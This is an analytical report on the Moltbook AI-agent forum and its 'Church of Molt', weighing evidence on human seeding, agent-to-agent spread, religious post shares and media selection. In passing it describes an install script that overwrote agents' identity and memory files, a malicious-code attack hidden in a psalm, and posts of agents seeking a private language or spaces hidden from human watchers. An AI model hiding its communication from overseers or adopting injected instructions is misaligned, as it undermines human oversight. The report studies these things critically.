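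- *MoltNet* (2026) lists several separate datasets with material from both 1 and 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around those dates.
- Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, four hours after the breach it had found supposedly took the site down. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so his discovery may have prompted an earlier shutdown.

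There was probably some interruption, but these records make a complete halt of 44 or 68 hours doubtful. If most agents kept posting, fewer of them have a long gap in their records, so the timing labels are less distorted. But then the shutdown is a much weaker experiment, and Li has little else to validate the labels with.

### Why the religion's share fell

The falls after the restart don't depend on the CoV, but they can't show by themselves that people had seeded the religion. Li reasons that if people had to keep pushing a theme, it would fade when they lost access. But all six themes faded, including "my human" talk, which Li attributes to the platform. It fell 3.93-fold, compared with 2.88-fold for the religion. Li's explanation is that the shutdown temporarily disrupted the suggestions in the instruction file, SKILL.md. If that explanation is right, a theme can fall more steeply than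 the religion did without people having pushed it.

The falls also went on for longer than the restart would explain. In the first version, with data up to 5 February, Li put "my human" talk after the restart at 7.0% of posts. Adding the next five days of data lowered that figure to 4.4% and the figure for hostility to humans from 0.14% to 0.06%. Owners who wanted to reconnect their agents could have done it within a day or two, so a theme that depended on them should have dropped and then levelled off or recovered. A continuing decline looks more like a fad wearing off or newcomers writing about other things.

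Li found that the mix of posts changed after the restart, with promotional posts rising from 20.1% to 28.0% and casual social posts falling by 59.8%. But the church's share of posts can fall simply because the total grows, even if its members post as much as before. Li also treats both a rise and a fall as evidence of human involvement, taking the rise in promotional posts as a sign that people with something to sell reconnected quickly, and the fall in cryptocurrency talk as a sign that people were behind that too.

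### The church's founding account

The account that announced the Church of Molt supports Li better than the six themes do as a group. In the first version, its CoV was above 2.0, which put it in the most irregular class. The shutdown alone can't explain that, because in an otherwise perfect four-hour series, a 44-hour gap can raise the CoV to at most about 1.51, and a 68-hour gap to at most about 1.94. Orders from rk are an obvious possible cause of the remaining irregularity, but so are a faster heartbeat and bursts of posts to recruit prophets.

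Moltbook had opened only the day before the announcement, so almost all of the gaps used to calculate the CoV must have come after it, once the church had members and people were talking about it. An owner who discovered that their agent had founded a religion would have had plenty of reasons to start giving it orders. The high CoV is modest evidence that a person steered the account at some point. To find out whether someone prompted the announcement itself, Li would need the account's posting rhythm before 20:40 on 29 January, but the agent had hardly had time to develop one.

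## Did the Church of Molt spread from agent to agent?

Even if rk did tell the agent to start a religion, the Church of Molt could still be good evidence about models, provided other agents took it up and passed it on without anyone asking them to. Its success would then be due to the agents, even though a person supplied the idea.

On a forum, it is easy to confuse joining a faith with spreading it. Every agent on Moltbook can read the founder's posts, so a church can gain hundreds of members who never recruit anyone. Such a church depends on its founder and fades when the founder stops posting. For a faith to spread without its founder, the members it gains must recruit others.

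*Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, gives a rough rule for when an idea spreads from agent to agent. If an agent has probability p of passing an idea to each agent it meets, the number of converts tends to grow exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others. If p is 5%, a convert has to meet more than 20 agents to produce more than one new convert on average. Below that level, each generation of converts is smaller than the last.

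### Looking for recruits who recruit

The researchers searched an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts, running to 18 March 2026, for ideas that had spread this way. Half of the posts mentioned mbc-20, a token that spammers had promoted heavily, and removing those posts left about 700,000. A keyword search cut these to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked out the posts that tried to get readers to pass something on, which left about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors.

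The researchers then looked for other posts that copied or resembled these by checking for shared links and unusual names, shared ten-word sequences, and similar overall meaning. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. In nearly every cluster, a few accounts had written most of the posts, and activity died out soon after those accounts stopped, although the clusters had at first looked like ideas spreading across the forum.

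The largest example was an invitation to post on a board called m/askmoltys. Seven accounts, probably all run by one person, posted it at the same regular rate. Some other agents reposted it, but there was no sign that anyone picked it up from them, and the board went quiet when the seven accounts stopped posting.

The Church of Molt was the only partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but other agents were more active than in the other clusters and kept posting briefly after the main poster slowed down. Fewer than ten of the posts that included the church's install command came from other agents.

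That is very few for a church that urged its recruits to preach and could edit their settings. According to *Mind Viruses*, the install script overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the church's own text. A ClawHub security scan of one version describes a milder script that creates SOUL.md or adds to it. Either way, an agent that preached after joining might have been following its new settings, regardless of what it thought of the theology. The researchers concluded that the church's files either weren't designed to make agents recruit others or didn't work as intended.

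They call this a light study, and it could have missed some kinds of spread. The search began with explicit requests to pass something on, so it might overlook a faith that caught on because agents liked the jokes. It also covered posts but not comments, where Emergence recruited. And an agent can join the church through its website without posting anything on Moltbook.

An experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion, however. When agents talked directly in pairs, the researchers got some ideas to pass through ten agents in a row. The same approach failed on a local imitation of Moltbook. Agents were more suspicious of messages from a social network, and unrelated posts diluted the idea until the reposts no longer persuaded other agents. None of the ideas was a religion, so this is only indirect evidence about the church.

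The experiment with pairs also suggests that a faith might lose its original content as it spreads. One idea began as an appeal for AI rights, but after several conversions, agents were passing on only a custom of taking other minds seriously.

Moltbook may also have been a poor place to make converts because its agents rarely replied to one another. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarizes a study by Williams and Ferdinand, who found that nearly all active agents became connected within a day but had far less two-way exchange than users of Reddit or Bluesky. They took this to mean that agents mostly broadcast.

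The most convincing case of a religious idea passing between agents involves Islam rather than the Church of Molt. Eudaemon_0, one of the forum's best-known agents, took up the Islamic distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off one's piety) and repeatedly applied it to other agents' behavior. It seems to have learned the distinction from AI-Noon, the agent with the prayer reminders. Scott Alexander, who described the episode in Astral Codex Ten, knew of no other agent that had done anything like it. He suspected that the cause was a messaging app built by Eudaemon_0's owner, which might have kept AI-Noon's words permanently in the agent's prompt. If he was right, the idea lasted because of the software, and it is not known to have spread from Eudaemon_0 to any other agent.

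### Founding and continuing

Agents on Moltbook founded many religions. Zhang and colleagues counted 50 boards about religion in their nine days of data. The best known, Crustafarianism's, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Alexander compared the supply of new "micro-religions" to that of early 19th-century New England, but after three days he saw a "graveyard of abandoned projects". Most had no supporters except the agent that started them. A few had one or two others that said they would help and then didn't.

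Alexander blamed the agents' limited ability to complete long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, succeeded half the time on programming tasks that take a person about four hours. He reasoned that a person could think up a religion and write a manifesto in four hours but couldn't build a lasting faith. He expected the four-hour limit to double every five months. If it has, it reached about 16 hours by December 2026, and agents on a similar forum today might do better.

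But an agent can run a church in short sessions. If it wakes every few hours and reads "look after the church" in its files, it only needs to work for a few minutes each time. Most of these agents probably lacked a standing instruction to continue. Their owners' prompts may not have helped. Alexander found only four people or agents who talked about their prompts, and most of the prompts amounted to "be crazy" or "go viral". Such a prompt gives an agent a reason to announce a new religion, but little reason to join someone else's or to return to its own a week later.

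Only two of the faiths, the Church of Molt and Emergence, still had a real following after the three days. Alexander thought a person might be guiding each founding agent directly, or might have given it a standing instruction to keep working on the religion. He openly doubted rk's account of an independent agent. His suspicion is reasonable, but survival alone doesn't prove it, because an agent can edit its own files and could have written the standing instruction itself. An agent might also come up with a religion unprompted and still need a person to keep it going.

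Emergence grew more simply, through TokhyAgent's hundreds of invitations. Its following is evidence that an account advertising this much will gain some recruits on a forum full of obliging language models. There is no comparable evidence that the people or agents TokhyAgent recruited then recruited others.

Unlike most of the other faiths, the Church of Molt was actively maintained. According to the chronicle on its website, the church deleted fake members, restored one member from a backup, added rituals and fended off more than 600 hacking attempts in its first week. An agent with access to the server could have done much of this, but the work required a person or an agent to keep returning to it.

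### What counts as a member?

The church's membership figures look like better evidence of spread. On 30 January, rk wrote "i woke up to 43 prophets" in a post reproduced by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. According to the chronicle, all 64 Prophet seats were filled within 14 hours. An agent that visited every four hours would have had about three chances to see the announcement in that time, so 64 agents could have joined without help from their owners.

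But joining took one command, which a person could run or have an agent run. The later version of the script, described on ClawHub, sends the church a name, a verse, an optional referral code and the answer to a small computing puzzle that slows down mass sign-ups. The script doesn't check that a language model is involved, and it offers a default verse for anyone who doesn't want to write one.

On 2 February, the church removed thousands of accounts that it didn't consider genuine, all with strings of hexadecimal digits for names. This left 358 members and vacated eight of the 64 Prophet seats. The church then required new members to have "a name that carries meaning", but one of the eight replacement Prophets was called DESKTOP-9AEHMMU, which looks like the default name of a Windows computer.

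Two of the other Prophets are also odd converts. Prophet 62, JesusCrust, tried to attack the website with malicious code hidden in a psalm but remained a Prophet. Grok, the chatbot on X, became a Prophet after answering the church's questions there. It supplied a psalm when Memeothy asked what it would add to the scripture. Grok was going along with a request rather than seeking out a religion, and Alexander noted that it lacked the software an agent needs to post on Moltbook.

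The figures below up to 6 February come from the church's chronicle, and the later ones come from ClawHub and New Humanist. The ClawHub page is undated, but its description of the church as "built in 34 days" suggests it was written in early March.

| Date (2026) | Members | Verses |
|---|---|---|
| 18 hours after founding | 128 | Over 100 |
| 31 January | 256 | Not stated |
| 2 February, after the removals | 358 | Not stated |
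| 4 February | 512 | 481+ |
| 6 February | 559 | 616 |
| Early March | 850+ | 1,200+ |
| June | 1,061 | Not stated |

The verse counts suggest that most members did very little. On 4 February, the scripture had fewer verses than the church had members. By early March there were about 1.4 verses per member, and joining accounted for one of those. A few keen Prophets could have written most of the rest.

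The church's growth also slowed sharply, which looks wrong for a faith that spreads by itself. The chronicle described each doubling of the membership as a sacred milestone and gave 1,024 as the next target. Membership grew from 128 to 256 in about a day and from 256 to 512 in four days. The next doubling took at least a month and perhaps more than four months. The church gained about 85 members a day up to 4 February, 11 a day from 6 February to early March, and two a day from then until June.

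The church grew from 559 members on 6 February to 1,061 in June, a net gain of 502. Even if every newcomer came through an existing member, the original 559 brought in fewer than one each in four months. Later deletions could hide some recruitment, but many newcomers must also have heard about the church from the press or from their owners.

The fast early growth is harder to interpret, because people were spreading the news at the same time. By the third day, rk's thread on X had more than 220,000 views, according to the chronicle, and Forbes had covered the church. Any of those readers could have sent an agent to join. On 3 February, Memeothy commissioned a human evangelist in Argentina through a site where agents hire people, and two days later a volunteer was preparing to preach at a market in Orlando.

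The church's referral codes credit the agent that invited a new member, so its server may hold a partial record of who recruited whom. A recruitment chain several agents long, with logs showing that no owner had ordered any of the steps, would be much stronger evidence of agent-to-agent spread than another thousand members.

### The church after March 2026

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March, and the church continued after the first wave of attention had passed. The membership claimed on the church's website in June doesn't show how many agents were still active, since nothing suggests that an agent has to do anything to remain a member.

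ClawHub's figures for the church's add-ons don't make the answer any clearer. One copy of the listing for the older add-on shows 2,700 downloads but only three current installs and four in total, going by the categories in Jeff's *Clawhub Skills Stats*. Security scanners and curious people could account for many of the downloads. The install count may be incomplete, because the church offered other ways to install its software. A later copy of the listing marks the add-on as "Suspicious" and recommends reviewing it before use.

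The newer add-on is much more restricted, perhaps because of such warnings. Its script never writes to SOUL.md. It can save the church's tenets in a separate file only if the user turns that option on, as ClawHub's audit of 3 May confirms. The instructions also tell an agent to join only if its owner has explicitly asked, and not to share the install command with other agents unless the owner approves.

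## How much of what agents write is religious?

The Church of Molt claimed 559 members on 6 February 2026. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34,905 agents had written at least one post on Moltbook by the end of the next day. Even if every claimed member had posted, the church's members made up only about 1.6% of those agents.

Several research groups have sorted Moltbook's posts by subject, but their figures disagree and they rarely give religion its own percentage, so the estimates here are rough. Posts about a particular AI religion probably made up less than 1% of the forum's ordinary writing. Several percent of posts used loosely religious vocabulary, and the share was higher in the first days. Talk about consciousness, identity and memory was much more common than either.

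### Counting words

The simplest method is to search for religious words. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,040 posts from 28 January to 8 February for 26 terms such as "crustafarian", "faith" and "sacred". The share of posts containing at least one of the terms fell from 14.3% on 29 January to 3.52% on 8 February. In comments, the share fell from 13.7% to 4.7%.

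The researchers warn that broad word lists also catch ordinary vocabulary, and they trust the direction of the change more than the percentages. Their caution is justified, because "faith" would match a post about acting in good faith. Moltbook's jargon adds more false matches, since "karma" is an agent's vote score and a "soul" is a settings file. One post called bread, olive oil and salt "the holy trinity of flavor". Another agent published an "Isnad Declaration". An isnad is the chain of narrators that Muslim scholars use to authenticate a saying of Muhammad, but the post was about proving an account's identity with cryptography.

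Word searches also miss some religious writing. A sermon about the Claw and the brittle shell might not contain any of the listed words, and an English list would miss a sermon in Chinese.

*The Moltbook Illusion*, the study of posting times, used a narrower word list aimed at the Church of Molt and got 0.51% before the forum's shutdown and 0.18% after it. The later figure is about a twentieth of what Price and colleagues found on 8 February. The two studies also collected different posts, but the difference in word lists probably explains most of the gap.

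### Letting software group the posts

Most of the other studies use topic modelling, usually with BERTopic. This program converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar wording get similar numbers. It then compresses the lists, groups posts with similar numbers and picks out the words that are unusually common in each group. A person or a simple program then names each group based on those words, for example "cryptocurrency".

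When software groups the posts, researchers don't have to choose search words in advance, but they still have to decide how many groups they want and what to do with posts that fit none of them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) sorts every post into one of 300 groups. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes 150 groups from post titles alone, then sorts those groups by hand into six themes. (This is a different Li from the author of the posting-time study.) Price and colleagues use software that finds dense clusters and leaves the remaining posts unsorted.

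The table gives the main results. "Technical" covers code, tools and the running of agents.

| Study | Posts analyzed | Dates (2026) | Method | Religious | Consciousness and identity | Technical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 20,040 | 28 Jan–8 Feb | Word search | 14.3%, falling to 3.5% | Not stated | Not stated | 3.6% on 29 Jan, peak of 16.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 106,136 English titles | Up to 4 Feb | 150 groups, six themes | No such theme | 30.9% | 22.0% | 18.0% |
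| Brach and colleagues | 232,497 | 27 Jan–7 Feb | Over 60 topics | One topic, share not stated | Several topics, share not stated | Several topics, share not stated | Several topics, share not stated |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 | 27 Jan–9 Mar | 13 categories | Not stated | Not stated | Top subject on 79.7% of 863 boards | Token minting alone at least 41% |
| Ayan, all posts | 2,194,643 | 27 Jan–29 Mar | Filter for token operations | Not stated | 2.8% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
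| Ayan, ordinary writing only | 815,735 | 27 Jan–29 Mar | 300 groups | Part of a 35.8% remainder | 7.4% | 29.2% | 10.6% |

Some of these figures are calculated from the published ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that minting made up 64.1% of posts on the main board, which held 63.4% of all posts, so minting was at least 41% of the total. For Ayan's data, the shares of all posts are the published counts divided by the full number of posts.

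All the figures come from a single forum, so they can't show whether agents write about religion more than people on Reddit do, or more than chatbots do in everyday use.

### Why the shares differ

The biggest difference between studies is whether they count token minting. On Moltbook, an agent could claim units of a cryptocurrency by posting a short line of code, which an outside program read before crediting the agent. Ayan found that these minting posts made up 62.8% of all posts. On 9 February, the busiest day, they were 356,484 of 371,221 posts, so religion's share of everything posted that day would be about one twenty-fifth of its share of the other posts.

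It seems fairer to leave out the minting posts, since they weren't meant for other agents to read. But even then, the total number of posts can change quickly for reasons unrelated to religion. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts per day rose from 12,176 in the week before Moltbook changed its instructions on 25 February to 31,629 in the week after. If a church had posted the same amount in both weeks, its share of posts would have fallen by more than 60%.

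The number of posts with religious words may have grown even though their share fell by three-quarters, from 14.3% on 29 January to 3.5%. Moltbook's homepage showed only 3,130 posts in total when Willison captured it on 30 January, so 14.3% can't have been more than about 450 posts. Brach and colleagues' data average about 19,000 posts a day, and 3.5% of that would be about 680.

The Church of Molt doesn't necessarily explain the peak either, since it announced itself only at 20:40 UTC on 29 January. The announcement may have set off a burst of religious posts in the last three hours of the day, or agents may already have been using words such as "sacred" and "faith", in which case the church adopted a common style. An hourly count would help to decide between these explanations.

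The share of posts about consciousness and identity is 7.4% in Ayan's data and 30.9% in Li and colleagues', though both used topic models. Ayan covered two months, while Li and colleagues covered only about the first week, when many agents were new and introducing themselves. Their categories also differ. Li and colleagues assigned every group of posts to one of six themes, even if some posts fit none of them well. Ayan left more than a third of ordinary posts in a remainder that includes food, sports, creative writing and religion. Excluding that remainder would raise the consciousness share to 11.6%.

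The treatment of financial posts can widen the range further. Removing the financial theme from Li and colleagues' data raises the share for consciousness to 37.6%, while putting the minting posts back into Ayan's data lowers the share there to 2.8%. A writer could find a figure in these studies to support the claim that agents are obsessed with their own minds, or the claim that they hardly care.

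Some results are counts rather than shares of posts. Zhang and colleagues counted mentions of social themes, including 99,952 of governance and 99,379 of the economy. The five largest themes total about 421,000 mentions, roughly three times the number of posts in the study, so these counts can't be read as percentages of posts. *When Agents Talk* counts only posts with at least 50 comments. Its "AI Church and Robotheism" group has 38 such posts, compared with 27 about consciousness and subjective experience and 97 about coordination between agents. Religion ranks ahead of consciousness there because the study selected posts by number of comments.

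Most of the topic studies also leave out comments, which matters for Emergence, the rival faith that recruited in comments on other agents' posts. Li and colleagues ranked its founder, TokhyAgent, tenth on the forum for outgoing interactions, with 1,768. A model trained only on post titles would miss nearly all of that preaching.

### How a small theme can look large

Topic models are good at finding repeated text. Price and colleagues' software could form a topic from as few as 15 similar posts, and it found 118 topics. A topic of 15 posts is 0.07% of the data but 0.85% of the list, so someone judging by the list would think the theme was about eleven times as common as it is.

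Several of the 118 topics were religious. One had the keywords "holy completion, infinite context, eternal prompt, amen", and another had "robotheism, church, covenant, corrigibility". (Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.) The researchers called this the "rapid codification of a platform religion". But none of the religious topics was among the ten largest. The tenth largest had 133 posts, so each religious topic made up at most 0.7% of the data.

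The clustering left 64.6% of posts without a topic. A prayer that agents repeat word for word will easily form a cluster, but a hundred different essays about faith might not. The size of a religious topic therefore depends on both how many agents write about the religion and how repetitive their posts are.

Brach and colleagues assigned each leftover post to the nearest topic. If Price and colleagues had done the same, their average topic would have been 2.8 times as large with the same set of posts. An essay about why an agent's memory files are sacred could end up in a religious topic because no other topic was closer.

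This makes the best-known result in *The Moltbook Files* hard to interpret. The paper lists a "quasi-religious" topic, with the words "sacred", "church" and "covenant", among the 16 most prominent. The topic is number 12, and BERTopic normally numbers topics from zero, starting with the largest, so it was probably the thirteenth largest at first. A topic in thirteenth place can hold anywhere from less than 1% to 7.7% of posts.

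Brach and colleagues identify the topic with Crustafarianism, as Price and colleagues do with theirs, but this may be partly wrong. None of the keywords they quote refers to claws, shells or molting, and "church" and "covenant" appear alongside "robotheism", which sounds like a separate faith. This makes little difference to a count of all religious posts, but it means these topics can't measure how popular the Church of Molt was.

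A single account can also fill a topic. In Price and colleagues' data, a persona called MizukiAI posted under the title "Help my dream come true - uwu queen" 413 times. Those posts took up four of the 118 topics, the largest of which ranked fifth overall. They weren't religious, but an agent that posted the same psalm 413 times would have had much the same effect. The software also produced two topics made up entirely of lobster emojis, which someone looking for lobster worship might count as two religious topics. It couldn't read the emoji, so it treated the posts as identical but still split them into two groups.

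The larger studies have the same problem:

- The most prolific authors in Brach and colleagues' data wrote about 5,000 posts each in 12 days, while the average topic had fewer than 3,900.
- In Ayan's data, the busiest author of ordinary posts wrote more than 3,000, and the median topic had 2,736.
- The most active 1% of authors in Ayan's data wrote 31.7% of the ordinary posts, and nearly 40% of authors posted only once.

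There is good reason to suspect this happened with religion, because *Mind Viruses* found that one agent wrote most of the posts about the Church of Molt. Researchers could check by counting the separate authors in each religious topic. A topic with 2,000 posts by 1,500 agents would be a sign of widespread interest, while the same number of posts by three agents would mostly reflect how those three were set up.

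### Religion or talk about the self?

Religious talk is hard to separate from other talk on Moltbook because the Church of Molt preached about the same things that agents discussed anyway. Its first tenet was that memory is sacred. An agent that had built a system to survive context overflow wrote, "Memory isn't documentation. It's who you are." The line resembles the church's scripture, but Li and colleagues quote it as an example of technical writing.

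The consciousness theme has many similar posts, in which agents wonder whether they really think or describe waking without memories and reading their own diaries. These posts don't name a faith or recruit for one, so they aren't religion-making, and most of them probably aren't spiritual language either. An agent can worry about losing its memory without saying anything religious, just as a person can worry about dementia. Some groups in the theme, such as one about an "existential soul", come closer, while others are only about gaining karma.

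*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traces much of this talk to the agents' settings. Identity files near the start of every prompt give each agent a name, desires and vulnerabilities, and the study calls the result "existential gravity". If this explanation is right, the share of posts about consciousness and identity, 7% to 31%, partly reflects how people configure OpenClaw agents, so it can't be taken as the models' own preference.

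Agents seem strongly drawn to writing about themselves. Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, selected 357 posts and 2,526 replies about science and still found that discussions of the agents' own memory, learning and self-reflection were prevalent. Counting all such material as religious would make religion look like one of the forum's main subjects and would misclassify a good deal of technical discussion as theology.

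Under a stricter definition, religion is a very small share of what agents write. Ayan names it as one of the themes in the remainder but doesn't say how many of the 300 groups it filled. The groups ranged from 574 to 5,296 posts. If religion filled one group, it made up between 0.07% and 0.65% of ordinary writing, or about 0.3% if the group was of typical size. Three typical groups would bring it to about 1%. These estimates are rough because the software tends to make groups of similar size whatever the subject, and some religious posts will have ended up in groups about consciousness.

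The share of posts on the Crustafarianism board was similarly low, at 153 of the roughly 137,500 posts in Zhang and colleagues' data, or about 0.1%. But believers could also post elsewhere, and board names on Moltbook are poor guides to content. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts on the chess board covered all sorts of topics but not chess.

The share of agents that founded a religion was even smaller. Zhang and colleagues counted 50 religious boards on a forum with 27,269 agents. If each board was a new faith with a different founder, about one agent in 545 started a religion. Some boards may have been about existing religions, and some founders may never have opened a board, so the true figure could be lower or higher. Even if it was five times as high, more than 99% of agents didn't found a religion. Alexander's claim that AIs without human tasks start founding religions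 may still be true of large forums, where a few founders are enough, but it doesn't describe well what a typical agent on Moltbook did.

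## How do screenshots, reposts and news stories choose what people see?

Posts about any particular AI religion probably made up less than 1% of the ordinary writing on Moltbook, yet the Associated Press explainer mentioned religion first in its headline. Much of that difference arose after the agents wrote their posts, when people chose which ones to screenshot, repost and report.

### From the founding post to the Associated Press

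The founding agent announced the Church of Molt on Moltbook at 20:40 UTC on 29 January 2026. The forum was a day old, so probably few people read the announcement there.

On 30 January, rk posted the story on X. In the thread, rk described a faith that appeared overnight while the agent's owner slept and had 43 prophets by morning. The thread didn't include the agent's settings or rk's earlier messages to it. By the third day, the thread had 220,000 views, roughly 860 for every member of the church.

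The first articles left out more. bne IntelliNews, a business news service, listed Crustafarianism among the groups that bots had organized and wrote that their behaviors emerged "entirely without human input", although even rk's thread mentioned an owner.

By 2 February the story had reached the technology newsletters. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* still mentioned the owner, reporting that "one person's agent" had created the religion and built its website. It presented this as fact, although only rk could know it, and added further down that nobody could independently verify some of the claims about Moltbook. Tech Brew (2026) opened by saying that over 1.5 million agents "posted manifestos, started a religion, and shilled crypto". The church's own count that day was 358 members, or about one for every 4,200 registered agents. A profile of Matt Schlicht in Fortune (2026)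 repeated a BBC report that some agents seemed to be inventing a religion, so its readers got the news third-hand.

The Associated Press explainer followed on 6 February. Huamani spent most of it on security holes and doubts about who had written the posts. The religion gets part of one sentence near the end, with a parenthesis about its five tenets and "The Book of Molt". Whoever wrote the headline put the religion in it and left out the doubts, so people who scrolled past without opening the article saw only the religion.

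The church's chronicle records the view count and an early Forbes article along with new rituals, so a recruit who reads it learns that the faith is famous.

### Favorites and creepy posts

Scott Alexander's *Best Of Moltbook*, published on 30 January, was also a selection, but he was open about it, calling the posts his favorites and linking each screenshot to the original. He warned readers that they couldn't log in and view the site without an agent, and he stopped looking himself when it became too slow to use. Most of his readers therefore saw Moltbook only through his screenshots.

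Astral Codex Ten began with the two Moltbook posts that had the most votes. The top post was about a routine coding task, which other agents praised as "solid work". In the second, written in Chinese, an agent complained that the older parts of its conversations were being compressed. It found it embarrassing to keep forgetting things and admitted that it had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first. It shared some tips and asked for better ones.

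That complaint is about the same problem as the church's story of the brittle shell. One agent wrote about forgetting as a nuisance and another as a sacred story with a lobster in it. Huamani and Platformer both mentioned the lobster religion and neither mentioned the complaint or the coding task. The agents' votes at that point favored the practical posts. (Votes on Moltbook are easy to fake, but it's hard to see why anyone would fake them for a coding task.)

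Alexander also checked some of what he chose, more thoroughly than most people who repost a screenshot will. An agent called Emma described something that had happened to it "last year", although OpenClaw had only come out at the very end of December. Alexander and other agents were skeptical. Emma pointed to a supporting Reddit post by its owner, which Alexander found was eight months old and included the assistant's name. He still couldn't tell how the agent had "remembered" the episode or whether the owner had suggested Emma's post.

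The written part of his collection mentions the Church of Molt only in a note added later. TechRadar featured the church much more prominently. Its list of the five creepiest things its writer had seen on Moltbook included a line of Crustafarian scripture about "the capacity for wonder itself". The title tells readers how the writer chose the items, so the list isn't dishonest, but people who see the scripture repeated without the title may not know it was chosen for being creepy.

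Nobody seems to have published a study of which Moltbook posts people shared or which ones reporters quoted. Such a study wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could collect the most widely shared screenshots from the first two weeks, match them to an archive of the forum, and compare the proportion of religious posts in the screenshots with the proportion in the archive. They would also learn how many screenshots match no post.

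### What happened when people checked the screenshots

Harlan Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He did a small version of this check on the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to accounts whose human owners were marketing AI messaging apps. "And the other is a post that doesn't exist," he wrote on X. 9to5Mac's *'Reddit for bots' Moltbook (probably) isn't being used to plot an AI* reproduces his post.

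All three screenshots are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, but for different reasons. One shows a post that doesn't exist, so someone must have invented it, and no agent wrote anything for people to select. For the other two, Stewart showed that the owners had a motive, but not who wrote the text. Field (2026), in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, reports his view that people had written, or at least directed, some of the viral posts.

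Stewart chose the screenshots because they were viral and about secret messages, so they can't represent the forum in general. Even three random posts would show little, because all three would be fake about 5% of the time if only 37% of posts were fake. None of his three was about religion. The Church of Molt would pass the test that the invented screenshot failed, since its founding post exists and its owner came forward. But it's still unclear what rk told the agent, and checking a screenshot can't show that.

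Platformer listed other popular posts on X about Moltbook that turned out to be fake. In one, an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Another showed a test that agents had supposedly designed to keep people out by requiring 10,000 clicks in under a second. Both are good jokes and, like the lobster church, make sense in a single image.

The most influential repost came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and shared screenshots of a post that asked for spaces where people couldn't watch. According to Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026), MIT Technology Review later reported that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post. Platformer called the screenshots fake. Karpathy partly backed down, calling much of the activity garbage.

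Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said on X that he had posed as "Agent #847,291" and posted one of the forum's most viral pieces, an AI manifesto, according to Euronews (2026). His claim seems to have no independent confirmation. It could be a confession, a boast or a joke, and nobody has published server logs that would show which.

The post that Karpathy shared was a plea for privacy, so it is probably not the manifesto. Karpathy had shared his screenshots by 30 January, when Moltbook's homepage showed 32,912 agents. If the number counts registrations, agent number 847,291 would also have joined too late to write that post. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, described a manifesto that called for total human extinction and had an article titled "The Final Deletion", and Girnus may have meant that one.

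### What people gained from a strange post

People could make money from attention at several points between the forum and the news. X pays some of its users a share of advertising revenue, and Karpathy complained that people were prompting or faking Moltbook posts to collect it. The owners whom Stewart traced had messaging apps to sell, and posts about agents wanting a private channel advertise such apps.

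Others had memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mostly on how many people are talking about them. One called MOLT launched alongside the forum and rose by more than 1,800% in a day, and the rise sped up after the investor Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on social media. According to bne IntelliNews, speculators also created coins named after Clawdbot, and these reached a market value of $16 million before they collapsed. The Daily Dot estimated that at least 19% of Moltbook's bots were launching coins.

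These incentives reward whatever spreads, and a religion is easy to share because it has a name, a mascot and a creed that fits in a caption. There is no evidence here that rk had anything to sell, though 220,000 views might have been enough of a reward. But once the church was famous, anyone who wanted readers had a reason to post about it, even if their agent would otherwise have written about something else.

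Vote counts may have made posts look more popular than they were. One person with several accounts could push a post up, as the researchers described in The Decoder had done, but a reporter who saw thousands of votes might reasonably think that thousands of agents liked the post. The extinction manifesto had tens of thousands of upvotes but few replies, one of which accused it of "edgy teenage energy".

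That mismatch is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone faked the votes, because replies were rare across the forum. In a working paper that Field cites, David Holtz of Columbia Business School found that more than 93% of comments got no reply and that over a third of messages were exact copies of viral templates. An agent can vote with one short command, while a reply takes a little more work. A post with many votes and few replies might therefore have got its votes from many agents that didn't comment, or from one person running a script.

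### How coverage sent agents to the church

News about the church could also change what happened on the forum. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* explains, citing an interview with Schlicht, that agents don't join Moltbook without human input. Usually an owner hears about the site and points an agent to it. An owner who had just read about a lobster religion might mention it in the same message, or tell the agent to join it.

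The agent then registers and adds a verse. The church now has one more member, and the next article can report the larger number. People seeded this convert, but in the article it looks like one more agent drawn to the faith.

It wouldn't have taken many such owners. If one view in a thousand of rk's thread had led somebody to send an agent, the church would have gained 220 members, nearly as many as it had on 31 January. Early growth of this size is therefore easy to explain without agents persuading each other, though this doesn't show that it happened that way.

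The whole forum grew quickly during the same days. Its homepage showed 3,130 posts on 30 January, and by 2 February Platformer reported more than 124,000 across nearly 15,000 boards. Most of the new posts were unrelated to the church. Some of the newcomers brought by the coverage added to the church, but together they probably reduced religion's share of the forum.

Newspapers seem to have brought in fewer converts than X did. The church grew much more slowly after the Associated Press explainer than before it. If general news had been the main source of recruits, growth should have picked up then. Many people who saw rk's thread probably already ran an OpenClaw agent or knew how to set one up, and most newspaper readers didn't.

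Agents could also respond to the attention directly. Platformer describes a post in which an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", after which other agents proposed a private language. Whether or not a person prompted that complaint, every agent that read it then had information in its context that people were watching, which may well lead a model to write posts that people want to screenshot. The church's chronicle could have had a similar effect on its members.

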